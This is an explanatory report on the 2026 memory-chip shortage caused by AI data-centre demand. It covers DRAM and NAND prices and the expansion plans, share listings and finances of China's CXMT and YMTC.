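# Chinese memory makers' expansion during the 2026 AI memory shortage

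## Memory chips and the shortage of 2026

Memory chips are semiconductor devices that store data in phones, laptops, cars and servers. Their price has mostly fallen over the decades, but it rose in 2026 because companies building data centres for artificial intelligence bought so much memory that other buyers ran short. The price of one standard chip quadrupled in little more than a year. Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM, the fast kind of memory at the centre of the shortage. China's two largest memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have responded with the biggest expansions in their history. Computer makers, Apple and many people in Washington disagree about whether American firms should buy the Chinese companies' chips.

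### DRAM, NAND and HBM

DRAM, or dynamic random-access memory, holds the data a processor is currently using. A DRAM chip stores each bit as a small electric charge, which leaks away within a fraction of a second unless the chip renews it, so the data is lost when the power goes off. NAND flash keeps its data without power. It is slower than DRAM but much cheaper per bit, and solid-state drives, memory cards and phones use it for storage.

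High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM chips connected by vertical wires and mounted right beside an AI processor. These processors calculate faster than ordinary memory modules can supply data. HBM moves far more data per second than those modules and uses less energy per bit.

A phone has a few gigabytes of low-power DRAM (LPDDR) for open apps, and NAND for photos and other data that must be kept when the power is off. A laptop uses DDR4 or newer DDR5 DRAM and a NAND solid-state drive for the same purposes. An AI server uses HBM for its AI processors, DDR5 modules for the general-purpose processors that run the rest of the machine, and NAND drives to store models and data. Orders for AI servers therefore also increase demand for the kinds of memory used in laptops, which became more important as 2026 went on.

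Gigabits (Gb), which the trade uses to price chips, are easy to confuse with gigabytes (GB), which shops use to describe a computer's memory. A gigabyte is eight gigabits, so the "8Gb" chip whose price the industry follows most closely holds one gigabyte, and a laptop with 8 GB of memory needs eight such chips.

### From wafer to working chip

A chip factory, or fab, starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 30 centimetres across. Over several months, its machines lay down films, print patterns on them with ultraviolet light and etch the films, repeating these steps hundreds of times. The printing step is called lithography. The older form uses deep ultraviolet light (DUV), and the newer form uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which can print finer lines. The manufacturer then tests the finished wafer and saws it into chips.

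A fab's memory output depends on how many wafers it can process per month (its capacity), how many chips fit on each wafer, how many bits each chip holds, and what share of the chips work (the yield). Finer lines make memory cells smaller, so more of them fit on a wafer.

As a hypothetical example, a fab might process 100,000 wafers a month, with room for 1,000 chips on each wafer. If 90% of the chips work, the fab makes 90 million good chips a month. If each chip holds 16 gigabits, or two gigabytes, that is 180 million gigabytes of memory a month.

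A single bad chip or connection can spoil a whole HBM stack, which lowers yield. If each chip in a stack of twelve, together with its connection, has a 99% chance of being sound, the whole stack has only about an 89% chance (0.99^12).

### Why AI demand leaves other buyers short

The shortage begins with the amount of wafer capacity each type of memory uses. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer capacity of a gigabyte of standard DRAM because of the extra stacking and bonding, according to a Micron executive's estimate cited in *A basic memory chip for everyday laptops hit $27.50 in October* (Rojas, 2026). This is a secondhand rule of thumb from a company that sells both products, but it is good enough to show the size of the effect.

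If the imaginary fab moves 20,000 of its 100,000 wafers to HBM, its supply of ordinary memory falls by a fifth, or 36 million gigabytes, to 144 million. The 20,000 wafers now produce 12 million gigabytes of HBM, a third of their previous output. The fab's total output drops by 13%, even though it is still running at full capacity.

One next-generation Nvidia processor could contain 384 GB of HBM by 2027, according to *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Each gigabyte of HBM uses as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, so that processor would use the capacity for 1,152 GB of ordinary DRAM, enough for 72 laptops with 16 GB each. Rojas's article mistakenly applies the three-to-one ratio to wafers as well, counting each wafer moved to HBM as three taken from PCs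 instead of one.

The big three memory makers have favoured cloud companies, which sign multiyear contracts and can afford higher prices, over device makers. CSIS puts the largest cloud companies' AI spending at more than $100 billion each. DRAM makes up as much as 30% of the input costs of a phone or laptop, so device makers are more sensitive to price increases. All three suppliers acknowledge that they favour HBM, and CSIS says SK hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, has shifted furthest towards it. CSIS also cites estimates that data centres will take between 50% and 70% of all memory chips produced in 2026.

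The shortage reached PC makers early. *DRAM Contract Price Nov. 2025* (2025), from the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce, reported that suppliers were serving server customers first and giving PC makers flat or reduced allocations. Supply was still tightening a year later. *10月DRAM价格再创新高，机构：四季度涨价态势延续* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, gives a forecast that the Korean companies will make at least 20% less PC DRAM in 2027 than in 2026. The big suppliers have also been retiring older products, according to *Limited Capacity and Order Shifts Drive March Consumer DRAM Price Surge* (2026), from TrendForce's price-tracking arm, DRAMeXchange. Many cheaper devices still use those older chips.

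HBM revenue nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, but sales of conventional memory grew even faster, so HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell, according to the research firm Counterpoint. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* reports that Counterpoint attributes this to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools and rely heavily on general-purpose servers that use standard DDR5. PC and phone makers are therefore bidding against cloud companies for output from the same production lines.

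By then, the incentive to make HBM instead of DDR5 had been weakening for a year. In October 2025, DRAMeXchange's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) reported TrendForce's forecast that DDR5 would be more profitable in 2026 than HBM3e, then the current HBM generation. CSIS's account, in which HBM crowds out all other memory, explains the start of the shortage better than it explains late 2026. A manufacturer that moved every HBM line back to DDR5 would get about three times as many gigabytes from those wafers, but cloud companies would be first in line to buy those too.

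Supply cannot rise quickly in response to higher prices, because a new fab takes years to plan, build and equip. Micron's two new plants in Idaho will not open until 2027 at the earliest, CSIS reports, and SK hynix's new plants are unlikely to ease the shortage before late 2027. The consultancy Deloitte, cited by Rojas, expects no meaningful new capacity until 2029 or 2030. The Chinese makers' new plants are due from 2027, Semafor reported in February 2026. Some buyers also cannot easily switch suppliers, because a device maker first has to test a supplier's chip in its own products. This process, called qualification, takes a long time for carmakers.

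Some buyers ordered more than they immediately needed because they feared prices would rise, which added to the pressure on supply. The size of this effect is disputed.

### Prices from late 2025 to November 2026

Memory chips have a contract price and a spot price, and reports of the shortage often confuse the two. Large buyers pay the contract price. According to *DRAM连续10个月刷新最高价* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, memory makers settle this price with device makers and module makers every month or quarter. Traders and smaller firms pay the spot price for chips available immediately. Spot deals are small, and their prices react faster.

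Headlines most often quote the contract price of an 8Gb DDR4 chip for PCs, which DRAMeXchange has tracked since June 2016, when it stood at $2.90. In October 2025 it reached $7.00, up from $6.30 in September, according to the South Korean newspaper Financial News (2025). The price had risen by double-digit percentages for seven months in a row, and it passed $7 for the first time since December 2018.

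Prices then rose much more steeply. In *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025), TrendForce raised its estimate of the increase in PC DRAM contract prices for the last quarter of 2025 to 25–30%. It forecast a rise of 55–60% in conventional DRAM prices for the first quarter of 2026, then raised that forecast to 90–95%. The 8Gb chip cost about $13 by March 2026, when its price paused. SemiMedia's *DRAM pauses after rally as NAND extends gains, Q2 rebound expected* (2026) attributed the pause to suppliers and PC makers having fixed most of the quarter's prices in January and February. The price began rising again in April and reached $26 in September, $27.50 in October and $28 in November. The eight chips needed for 8 GB of memory thus went from $56 to $224 in thirteen months.

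Rojas is wrong to call October's price the nineteenth straight monthly record. The price did not rise in March, which ended a run of eleven monthly increases. The early increases were also not records, since as late as September 2025 the chip was still cheaper than it had been in 2018. *낸드값 23개월 만에 꺾였다…D램 상승폭도 둔화* (2026), an article in the South Korean business daily 이데일리, reports that the price then rose for eight months in a row to a new high in November.

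The price of DDR5, which newer machines use, rose faster. TechRadar gives the contract price of a 16Gb DDR5 chip as $8.70 in October 2025 and $48 in September 2026, more than five times as much. 东方财富网 puts it at about $52 in October 2026, the tenth monthly record in a row.

Spot prices diverged from contract prices. Financial News reported that one grade of the 8Gb DDR4 chip rose from $2.40 in May 2025 to $8.95 in early November, evidently on the spot market. On 25 March 2026, while the contract price was unchanged at about $13, DRAMeXchange's *Daily Express* (2026) listed a faster grade at $34.00 on the spot market. By 27 November that grade cost $42.71, according to *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족* (권, 2026), an article on the South Korean site iNews24.

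| Date | Chip | Contract price | Spot price |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to early November 2025 | DDR4 8Gb | $7.00 (Financial News) | $8.95, slower grade (Financial News) |
| March 2026 | DDR4 8Gb | about $13 (SemiMedia) | $34.00 (DRAMeXchange) |
| November 2026 | DDR4 8Gb | $28.00 (东方财富网) | $42.71 (권) |
| October to November 2026 | DDR5 16Gb | about $52, October (东方财富网) | $60.33, November (권) |

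Between March and November, the spot price that small buyers paid for the DDR4 chip rose by about a quarter, while the contract price that large buyers paid more than doubled. Small buyers paid about 2.6 times as much as large buyers in March and about 1.5 times as much in November. Most of the rise in contract prices after March therefore came from large buyers catching up with what small buyers had been paying since the spring.

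The average price of all DRAM sold in the third quarter of 2026 was $1.90 per gigabit, according to Counterpoint. An 8Gb DDR4 chip, at $26 in September, cost $3.25 per gigabit, about 70% more. Long-term agreements probably explain part of the gap, because many of them cap what cloud companies pay. Even so, the average was well above earlier prices. A Counterpoint director recalled prices of 20 to 30 cents per gigabit, and server modules cost about $1 per gigabit at the peak of the last boom, in 2018.

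Counterpoint put global DRAM revenue in the third quarter at just under $200 billion, 369% more than a year earlier, while shipments rose only about 4%. If both percentages cover the same twelve months, the average price of a bit rose to about four and a half times its earlier level (4.69 divided by 1.04). TechRadar's wording could also mean that shipments grew 4% from the previous quarter, in which case the yearly multiple would be different. Higher prices account for most of the revenue growth on either reading, because revenue rose roughly 25% between the second quarter and the third.

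That last figure comes from TrendForce, whose third-quarter total of $192.6 billion is close to Counterpoint's. *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026), in the electronics trade publication Evertiq, reports that Samsung took 37.8% of the revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%. Their combined 87% is somewhat less than the 95% of global supply that CSIS credits to them, and it leaves about $25 billion a quarter for all other makers, including CXMT. TrendForce attributes that quarter's rise in contract prices to North American cloud companies, which ordered more server modules after already signing multiyear agreements.

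Shipments of phones and PCs meanwhile fell by about 20%, TechRadar reports. Samsung, which makes both memory chips and phones, made a record operating profit of 107.4 trillion won (roughly $80 billion) in the quarter, while its mobile and network division lost money.

By the end of November, price increases were getting smaller. The 8Gb chip rose by only 1.8% that month, and its spot price was slipping by about 1% from one quotation to the next. TrendForce expected conventional DRAM contract prices to rise by only 10–15% in the fourth quarter, because price ceilings in long-term agreements cover nearly half of the volume buyers purchase and PC and phone makers are close to the most they can pay. 财联社 reports that some suppliers asked for increases of 15–20% and that customers' resistance delayed large deals.

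Prices can rise more slowly without chips becoming easier to get. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026), an article in the Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes, cites industry sources who expect supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% over the next two to three quarters. TrendForce, however, expects total shipments to grow in the fourth quarter. The two forecasts are consistent only if Han's sources meant the supply left for smaller buyers after the cloud companies get their chips.

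The NAND market has already begun to weaken. The contract price of the standard chip for memory cards and USB sticks fell by 8% in November, to $28.20, its first drop in 23 months, according to 东方财富网's *NAND合约价23个月来首次下跌！存储超级周期见顶之争升温* (2026). Spot prices had already dropped by about 20%. The chip is an old design, and 이데일리 attributes the fall to customers switching to other kinds of NAND because this one had become so expensive and scarce. Demand from data centres has weakened too. 권 reports that Chinese cloud companies have sharply cut their 2027 orders for solid-state drives, by more than North American customers added, because they cannot get enough AI processors, have large stocks and are slow to earn money from AI. Both kinds of memory were therefore scarce for most of 2026, but by December the shortage was mainly of DRAM.

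### CXMT, YMTC and SMIC

CXMT (ChangXin Memory Technologies), based in Hefei in eastern China, is the country's largest DRAM maker and the fourth largest in the world. It makes the kind of memory that is scarcest. Its customers include Huawei, the Chinese phone and network equipment company.

YMTC (Yangtze Memory Technologies), based in Wuhan, is China's largest maker of NAND. According to Counterpoint figures cited by 권, it had 14% of the world's NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung with 25% and SK hynix with 22%. The price of NAND, YMTC's main product, has begun to fall.

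SMIC (Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation) is China's largest contract chipmaker and mainly makes chips that other companies design. It is not one of the two memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, though it often appears in the same news stories. It is relevant here because it needs much of the same manufacturing equipment.

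## What CXMT and YMTC are building, and why now

CXMT and YMTC both plan to start production at new plants by 2027 and to keep adding capacity after that. Nikkei Asia's *China's CXMT and YMTC to massively expand memory output amid global crunch* first reported the outline of these plans in February 2026. Since then, CXMT has raised more than twice what it planned on the Shanghai stock exchange, YMTC's parent company has applied to list there too, and reporters have learned of several more plants.

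### What Nikkei Asia reported

Nikkei Asia reports that CXMT is expanding its plants in Shanghai to a total of two or three times the capacity of its home base in Hefei. It planned to start installing equipment around the second half of 2026 and begin production in 2027. The plants will make DRAM for servers, computers, cars and other electronics, and CXMT is also adding HBM lines in Shanghai. Its plants in Hefei and Beijing were already running at full capacity, and demand was very high, mainly from Chinese companies.

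YMTC was building its third plant in Wuhan, with production also planned for 2027. The company had been a NAND maker, but it had decided to use half of the new plant's capacity for DRAM and to work with a Chinese memory assembler on HBM for AI processors. It had started developing DRAM more than two years earlier and had finished work on its own products.

All of these details come from unnamed sources who spoke to Nikkei Asia, and neither chipmaker answered its questions. One source worked for a YMTC supplier. Suppliers are well placed to know about a new plant because they sell the equipment and materials for it, but they also have an interest in talking up a customer's prospects. The source's prediction that good DRAM and HBM from YMTC are "only a matter of time" deserves less weight than the reported decision to split the plant.

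Named sources give more modest estimates. The market research firm Yole Group estimated that CXMT had about 11.1% of the world's DRAM capacity and would have about 13.9% by 2027. Gary Huang, Yole's head of Asia, said the firm's checks with suppliers showed Chinese makers expanding. A gain of less than three percentage points is hard to reconcile with plants two or three times the size of Hefei, unless those plants fill slowly, as later estimates suggest they will.

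### CXMT in Shanghai, Hefei and Beijing

The most detailed estimates come from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, which combined CXMT's filings with its own model of the memory market. In *China’s CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that the company's capacity was about 265,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. They expect it to be about 350,000 at the end of 2026, 420,000 at the end of 2027 and 500,000 at the end of 2028. The 350,000 figure also appears in the title of Li (2026), *CXMT's US$4B IPO fuels DRAM capacity race toward 350,000 wafers a month*. That capacity would place CXMT just behind Micron, which SemiAnalysis estimates at 385,000.

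Wang and colleagues estimate that the Shanghai site could process more than 400,000 wafers a month when full. This fits the February report, because if Shanghai is to be two or three times as large as Hefei, then Hefei processes between 133,000 and 200,000 wafers a month, which leaves a plausible remainder for Beijing. But Shanghai adds no capacity before 2027, and CXMT's total then rises by only 150,000 wafers a month over two years, with some of that increase coming from Hefei and Beijing. The Shanghai site would therefore be less than 40% full at the end of 2028.

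On 24 July, three days before CXMT's shares began trading, a former CXMT manager gave investors a faster timetable on a call arranged by Goldman Sachs, according to 腾讯财经's *长鑫上市前，高盛紧急召开电话会*. He expected the expansions in Hefei, Shanghai and Beijing to be in full production before 2028, another very large base to start contributing after 2028, and total capacity to more than double by 2030. He had run marketing and sales at CXMT and left in August 2024, so his knowledge of the construction schedule may be out of date.

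CXMT's building speed gives his timetable some support. *China's CXMT Eyes Second Beijing Fab To Fight Memory Shortage* (Leong, 2026) reports that CXMT needs about 12 months to build a cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab makes its chips, while its rivals need about two years. But CXMT must then fill the hall with machines, and SemiAnalysis sees little room for it to go faster than it does now.

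Estimates of CXMT's current capacity also differ. In August 2026 Leong put it at about 200,000 wafers a month from two fabs, well below SemiAnalysis's figure for the end of 2025. CXMT's management counts three fabs, so Leong's total is probably old or incomplete. The 11.1% share Yole gives CXMT would be about 226,000 wafers a month if world capacity is roughly two million, as SemiAnalysis estimates.

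At the other extreme, the research firm Citrini puts CXMT at 720,000 wafers a month. That is about what SemiAnalysis estimates for Samsung, the world's largest DRAM maker, and it cannot be CXMT's figure for 2026. It could be the total once every current project is complete, since 350,000 wafers from Hefei and Beijing plus 400,000 from a full Shanghai site come to 750,000. On SemiAnalysis's schedule, CXMT would reach that level well after 2028.

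CXMT may also build a second fab in Beijing. Chen (2026), in *CXMT reportedly weighs second Beijing DRAM fab as Chinese cities compete*, describes early financing talks with entities backed by the city government over a site in the Yizhuang district. Leong names the governing body of the local development zone as one of the parties. No capacity or opening date has been published, and the talks may fail.

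Shilov (2026) reported in August, in *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*, that CXMT's most ambitious aim is to reach that share with a sixth very large fab. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's 500,000 wafers a month to be about 17% of world DRAM supply at the end of 2028, which implies about 2.4 million a month from all other makers. To hold 30% of capacity, CXMT would need more than a million wafers a month, even if no rival added capacity in 2029 or 2030. Doubling its present capacity, as the former manager expects, would leave it far short. Shilov also notes that access to advanced chipmaking tools limits the plan.

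Part of the new capacity will go to HBM. Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, but they expect 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028. Subtracting these from the totals leaves 260,000 wafers a month for ordinary DRAM at the end of 2025 and 400,000 three years later. CXMT's capacity would grow by 235,000 wafers a month, of which 140,000 would make memory for phones, PCs and ordinary servers.

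### YMTC in Wuhan

YMTC has expanded its plans since February. On 14 April 2026 Reuters, citing three people not authorised to speak to the media, reported that the company planned two fabs in addition to the third one in Wuhan. Each of the three new fabs would process 100,000 wafers a month when fully running. YMTC's two existing fabs process 200,000 a month between them, so the plans would bring its total to 500,000. YMTC did not comment.

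Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold* adds, from the same Reuters sources, that the third fab should reach 50,000 wafers a month by 2027 and that YMTC had not yet settled dates or sites for the other two. It wrongly says the third fab will double YMTC's capacity. Adding 100,000 wafers a month to 200,000 is a 50 percent increase. The starting figure is also uncertain, since *SSDs*, from the German technology news site heise, gives a range of 160,000 to 200,000 for the existing fabs.

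YMTC will build one of the two later fabs, its fourth, in Wuhan and plans to start construction in 2027, according to November Reuters reporting relayed in Jornal 24 Horas' *YMTC planeja usar até 70% de equipamentos chineses em nova fábrica* (2026). The fab will make the company's most advanced NAND, with more than 300 layers of memory cells, mostly for data centres and AI. YMTC had not yet placed formal orders for the machines. It wants Chinese suppliers to provide as many as 70% of them, a larger share than at its existing plants, as *YMTC targets up to 70% Chinese tools for new NAND fab* (Wang, 2026) also reports.

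Published dates for YMTC's new output run from late 2026 to 2028, mostly because they refer to different stages. The Reuters sources expected the third fab to start operating in late 2026. Nikkei Asia's sources gave 2027 for production, a gap heise attributes to the machines, which would take more than six months to arrive and go into mass production after the building was complete. The 2028 date comes from a forecast for the whole company. A forum of China specialists at a South Korean government research institute expects YMTC's capacity to rise from about 200,000 wafers a month to 390,000 in 2028, according to 권 (2026), in *中 YMTC, 낸드 물량서 'SK하이닉스' 앞지르나…'청주 19조'로 맞선다*.

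That forecast looks optimistic. Even with its third fab full, YMTC would have capacity for 300,000 wafers a month, so the other 90,000 would have to come from a fourth fab that it has not started building. YMTC would need to build, equip and nearly fill that fab within two years, although it expects to fill only half of the third by 2027.

The same article by 권 cites a forecast from the research firm Omdia that YMTC will start 666,000 NAND wafers in the fourth quarter of 2027, against 450,000 at SK hynix. These are evidently totals for three months, since SK hynix's figure then comes to 1.8 million a year, which agrees with heise's statement that it processes just under two million. YMTC's comes to 222,000 a month, close to the 225,000 it would start with its two old fabs at 200,000 and half of the 50,000 wafers expected from the third. Omdia's forecast therefore fits the report that YMTC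 will use half of the third fab for DRAM.

| Project | Product | Planned wafers per month | Start | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT, Hefei and Beijing (existing fabs) | DRAM | about 350,000 by the end of 2026, up from 265,000 a year earlier | in production, still expanding | Wang and colleagues |
| CXMT, Shanghai | DRAM and HBM | two to three times Hefei; over 400,000 when full | equipment from the second half of 2026, output from 2027 | Nikkei Asia; Wang and colleagues |
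| CXMT, second Beijing fab | DRAM | no figure | no date; early financing talks | Chen; Leong |
| CXMT, further very large base | DRAM | no figure | after 2028 | 腾讯财经 |
| YMTC, third Wuhan fab | half NAND, half DRAM | 50,000 by 2027; 100,000 when full | late 2026 or 2027 | Reuters; Tom's Hardware; Nikkei Asia |
| YMTC, fourth Wuhan fab | NAND, over 300 layers | 100,000 | construction from 2027 | Reuters; Jornal 24 Horas |
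| YMTC, fifth fab | no product given | 100,000 | no date or site | Reuters; Tom's Hardware |

### CXMT's share sale and profits

CXMT applied in December 2025 to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai stock exchange's board for technology companies, and planned to raise 29.5 billion yuan, then about $4.1 billion. It first sold about 6.7 billion shares at 8.66 yuan each, which brought in the 57.9 billion yuan reported in *China chipmaker CXMT jumps 466% after record-breaking Shanghai IPO* (Cheng, 2026). It then issued another billion shares under an over-allotment option, which allows a company to issue extra shares when demand is strong. This raised the total to 66.6 billion yuan, or 66.3 billion after costs, according to IT之家's *长鑫科技超额配售选择权全额行使，新增发行10.03亿股* (2026).

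CXMT's shares began trading on 27 July and closed that day at 49 yuan, 466% above the offer price of 8.66 yuan. This made CXMT the most valuable company on China's mainland exchanges, according to Xinhua's *China's leading memory chipmaker CXMT surges 466 pct after blockbuster IPO* (2026). CXMT received none of that gain because it had already sold its shares at the offer price. The market value was also a poor guide to what the whole company would sell for, because under 7% of the shares would be free to trade at first, as CXMT's listing announcement warned (长鑫科技, 2026).

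Of the 29.5 billion yuan CXMT planned to raise, the prospectus allocated 20.5 billion to upgrading production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion to longer-term research, and it did not mention HBM, Wang and colleagues found. It did not earmark money for new plants in Shanghai, but upgrades also raise output. The sale left CXMT with almost 37 billion yuan more than planned. In September it announced a 35 billion yuan investment in wafer testing and product development, and it will pay for much of this from the surplus, according to Yicai Global's *CXMT to Invest USD5.2 Billion to Enhance R&D, Memory Wafer Testing Capabilities*.

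CXMT has made more in profit than it raised in its share sale. It forecast in its prospectus that revenue for the first half of 2026 would be 110 to 120 billion yuan and net profit 50 to 57 billion. Revenue was 150.3 billion and net profit 77.6 billion, according to IT之家's *长鑫科技黄丹阳：展望 2026 年下半年，全球 DRAM 产品供给紧缺格局将继续延续* (2026). In the third quarter CXMT had revenue of 118.7 billion yuan and a profit of 54.4 billion, which brought its profit for the first nine months to 132 billion, according to 每日经济新闻's *长鑫科技：2026年前三季度净利润1320.4亿元 同比扭亏为盈* (2026). It made a loss in the same months of 2025.

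Leong estimates that a new DRAM fab usually costs more than $10 billion, or about 68 billion yuan. At that minimum, the share sale would pay for roughly one fab, and nine months of profit would pay for nearly two more. A site as large as the one in Shanghai will cost several times as much. Still, the company earns enough to start building without waiting for outside investors.

High prices account for most of CXMT's profit. Wang and colleagues estimate that in the first quarter of 2026 CXMT shipped only 11% more memory than in the previous quarter, while its average price rose 57%. CXMT spends over 30% more than the big three to make the same amount of DDR5, which would be a serious handicap in a normal market. But *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026) reports that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 89.5% in the third quarter. If its prices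 halved and its costs stayed the same, the margin would still be about 79%.

CXMT's rapid profit growth has stopped for now. Its third-quarter profit was only 3% higher than in the second quarter (郑, 2026, *直击长鑫业绩说明会*), although revenue rose 19%.

### State shareholders and part-owned fabs

CXMT would not have survived to see these prices without local government money. When the project began in 2016, investment companies owned by the city of Hefei put up 14.4 billion of the 18 billion yuan for its first phase, according to Wang and colleagues. CXMT then lost money for most of a decade, and even after its first annual profit, in 2025, it had accumulated losses of about 36.7 billion yuan. Hefei's investment companies never sold their shares, and few private funds would have waited that long.

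Qinghui Jidian, one of these Hefei companies, was the largest shareholder at the time of the listing, with 21.67%. State investors, including a national chip fund, Hefei and the surrounding province of Anhui, still hold well over 30%. CXMT says it has no controlling shareholder, and its prospectus lists this as a governance risk. The Chinese internet company Alibaba owns nearly 4% of CXMT and is one of its main customers.

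CXMT also shares ownership of its fabs. It is entitled to less than a third of the profits of two subsidiaries, Changxin Xinqiao and Changxin Jidian Beijing. But agreements with other investors give it about three quarters of the votes in each, so it includes all of their revenue and profit in its group accounts. The group earned a profit of 7.14 billion yuan in 2025, of which 1.87 billion belonged to CXMT's own shareholders. SemiAnalysis warns that the group figure overstates their profit about fourfold.

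The 2026 results above already exclude the other investors' share, so this warning does not apply to them. The gap has also narrowed. CXMT's later results imply that its own shareholders' profit in the first quarter was about 25 billion yuan. Wang and colleagues give a first-quarter net profit of $4.8 billion, or about 33 billion yuan. If that is the whole group's profit, CXMT's shareholders were by then entitled to about three quarters of it.

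Part-ownership helps CXMT build several fabs at once, because outside investors can pay for most of a fab while CXMT keeps control of it and uses its own cash elsewhere. The talks in Beijing would fit this pattern, since Leong describes the possible backers as state-linked groups that have supported CXMT before. According to Chen's report, Chinese cities are also competing for memory plants. They hope for growth like Hefei's, where more than 400 chip-related companies now operate around CXMT, according to media reports cited by Xinhua.

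### The share sale planned by YMTC's parent

YMTC's parent company, known in English as CCSH, wants to raise 33 billion yuan (about $4.9 billion) on the STAR Market. CCSH owns all of YMTC, which brings in over 90% of the group's revenue, according to 황 (2026) in *CXMT 이어 中 YMTC도 IPO 본격화⋯6.8조원 조달 추진*. The preliminary prospectus allocates 20.8 billion yuan to upgrading production lines and 12.2 billion to research and development, Nordqvist (2026) reports in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*. New investors would own 10% to 12% of the company.

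The exchange accepted YMTC's application on 21 August 2026. Some reports date the filing to May, when the company's plans to list became public. Acceptance starts the exchange's review but is not approval, according to TechNode's *NAND maker YMTC’s RMB33 billion Shanghai IPO application accepted* (2026). In late August the offer had no price or date, so YMTC was still only planning to raise the 33 billion yuan, while CXMT had already received its money.

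YMTC's finances have improved almost as sharply as CXMT's. The group lost 19.2 billion yuan in 2023, then made profits of 6.8 billion in 2024 and 14.2 billion in 2025. In the first three months of 2026, it made a profit of 33.4 billion yuan on revenue of 47 billion. 황 reports that its gross margin rose from 35.3% in 2025 to 76.8% in that quarter because its average NAND price was 173% above the 2025 average. Its production lines were running at nearly full capacity.

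YMTC still has reason to sell 33 billion yuan of shares after earning a profit of 33.4 billion yuan in one quarter, because its investment in plants and other long-term assets has far exceeded its profits. It spent about 96.4 billion yuan on these assets between the start of 2023 and March 2026, according to Nordqvist. Its profits over the same period, after subtracting the 2023 loss, were only about 35 billion yuan, nearly all of it earned in the final three months. At its average rate of spending, the share sale would cover a little over a year, and YMTC now plans to build faster than before.

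YMTC's income is also less secure than CXMT's, now that NAND prices have begun to weaken. The prospectus warns that new supply or slower growth in demand could push down NAND prices, and that the fixed costs of YMTC's factories would magnify the effect on profit. Using half of the third fab for DRAM would reduce YMTC's dependence on NAND, if its DRAM is good enough to sell.

### Market shares

Published market shares for the two companies differ widely, even for the same period, because some analysts measure wafer capacity, others measure bits of memory shipped, and others measure revenue.

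| Company and measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| CXMT, DRAM capacity, 2025 | 11.1% (Yole) or about 13% (SemiAnalysis) | Nikkei Asia; Wang and colleagues |
| CXMT, DRAM bits shipped, 2025 | 9% (SemiAnalysis) | Wang and colleagues |
| CXMT, DRAM revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 9%, up from 5% a year earlier (Counterpoint) | 박 |
| YMTC, NAND capacity, 2025 | about 12% (Yole) | Nikkei Asia |
| YMTC, NAND bits shipped, third quarter of 2026 | 16%, up from 12% a year earlier (Counterpoint) | 권 |
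| YMTC, NAND revenue, third quarter of 2026 | 13% (Counterpoint) | 권 |

CXMT gets fewer bits from each wafer than the big three do, so its share of the world's wafer capacity overstates how much memory it will supply. SemiAnalysis expects it to have 17% of DRAM wafer capacity in 2027 but only 12% of the bits.

Adding capacity has not always increased CXMT's share of revenue. 박 reports that its share fell from 10% in the second quarter of 2026 to 9% in the third, although its revenue was still growing. SK hynix's DRAM revenue rose by more than 40% in the same quarter. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's share could fall further as its rivals sell more of the next generation of HBM, which CXMT does not make.

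YMTC overtook Kioxia of Japan in the second quarter of 2026 to become the third-largest NAND supplier by bits shipped, and it kept that place in the third quarter. Its shipments grew by about 50% in a year, faster than those of any other major maker. By revenue, however, it ranked fifth, because it sells fewer of the expensive solid-state drives used in AI servers. YMTC's prospectus ranks it third by revenue, but the company calculated that ranking itself from TrendForce data for the first quarter.

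### The Chinese case for expansion

CXMT's chairman, Zhu Yiming, told investors in July that the company had been expanding throughout its existence, and its managers present the new plants as a continuation of that expansion. Between 2023 and 2025 its sales volume grew by 84% a year, while demand still exceeded supply. Zhu named volume as the main reason for revenue growth in those years, according to 第一财经's *长鑫科技：DRAM产品供不应求* (2026). SemiAnalysis's emphasis on prices is consistent with this because it concerns the period from late 2025 onwards.

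The second part of the argument is that order books are full. CXMT's customers include Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Lenovo, Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo, according to a letter that its sponsoring bank filed for the listing. In November the company's president, Cao Kanyu, said that the shortage was continuing, with DDR5 still in short supply, and that AI servers and new AI-capable phones and PCs were raising demand. Management expects revenue to grow in the fourth quarter and again in 2027, according to 张 (2026), *长鑫科技业绩会回应新工艺、长期供货协议、业绩预期等问题*.

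Long-term contracts would make those expectations safer, but reports differ on whether CXMT has any. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reports that the company had signed long-term supply agreements with several major customers. 郑 and 张 describe it as negotiating them. Their more cautious version is probably right, because their accounts are in Chinese and 张's draws on the company's own record of the briefing.

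Beijing wants China to be self-sufficient in chips, with Chinese companies able to buy what they need from Chinese suppliers. *What is YMTC, the latest contender in China’s memory-chip IPO push?* (Liu, 2026) links both companies' listings to this policy. State media present foreign restrictions as the reason for the policy. The Global Times argues that tighter US export controls are speeding up the drive for self-sufficiency, and Xinhua quotes Gong Chao, a researcher at Tongji University, who names that drive and AI demand as the two forces behind the current boom.

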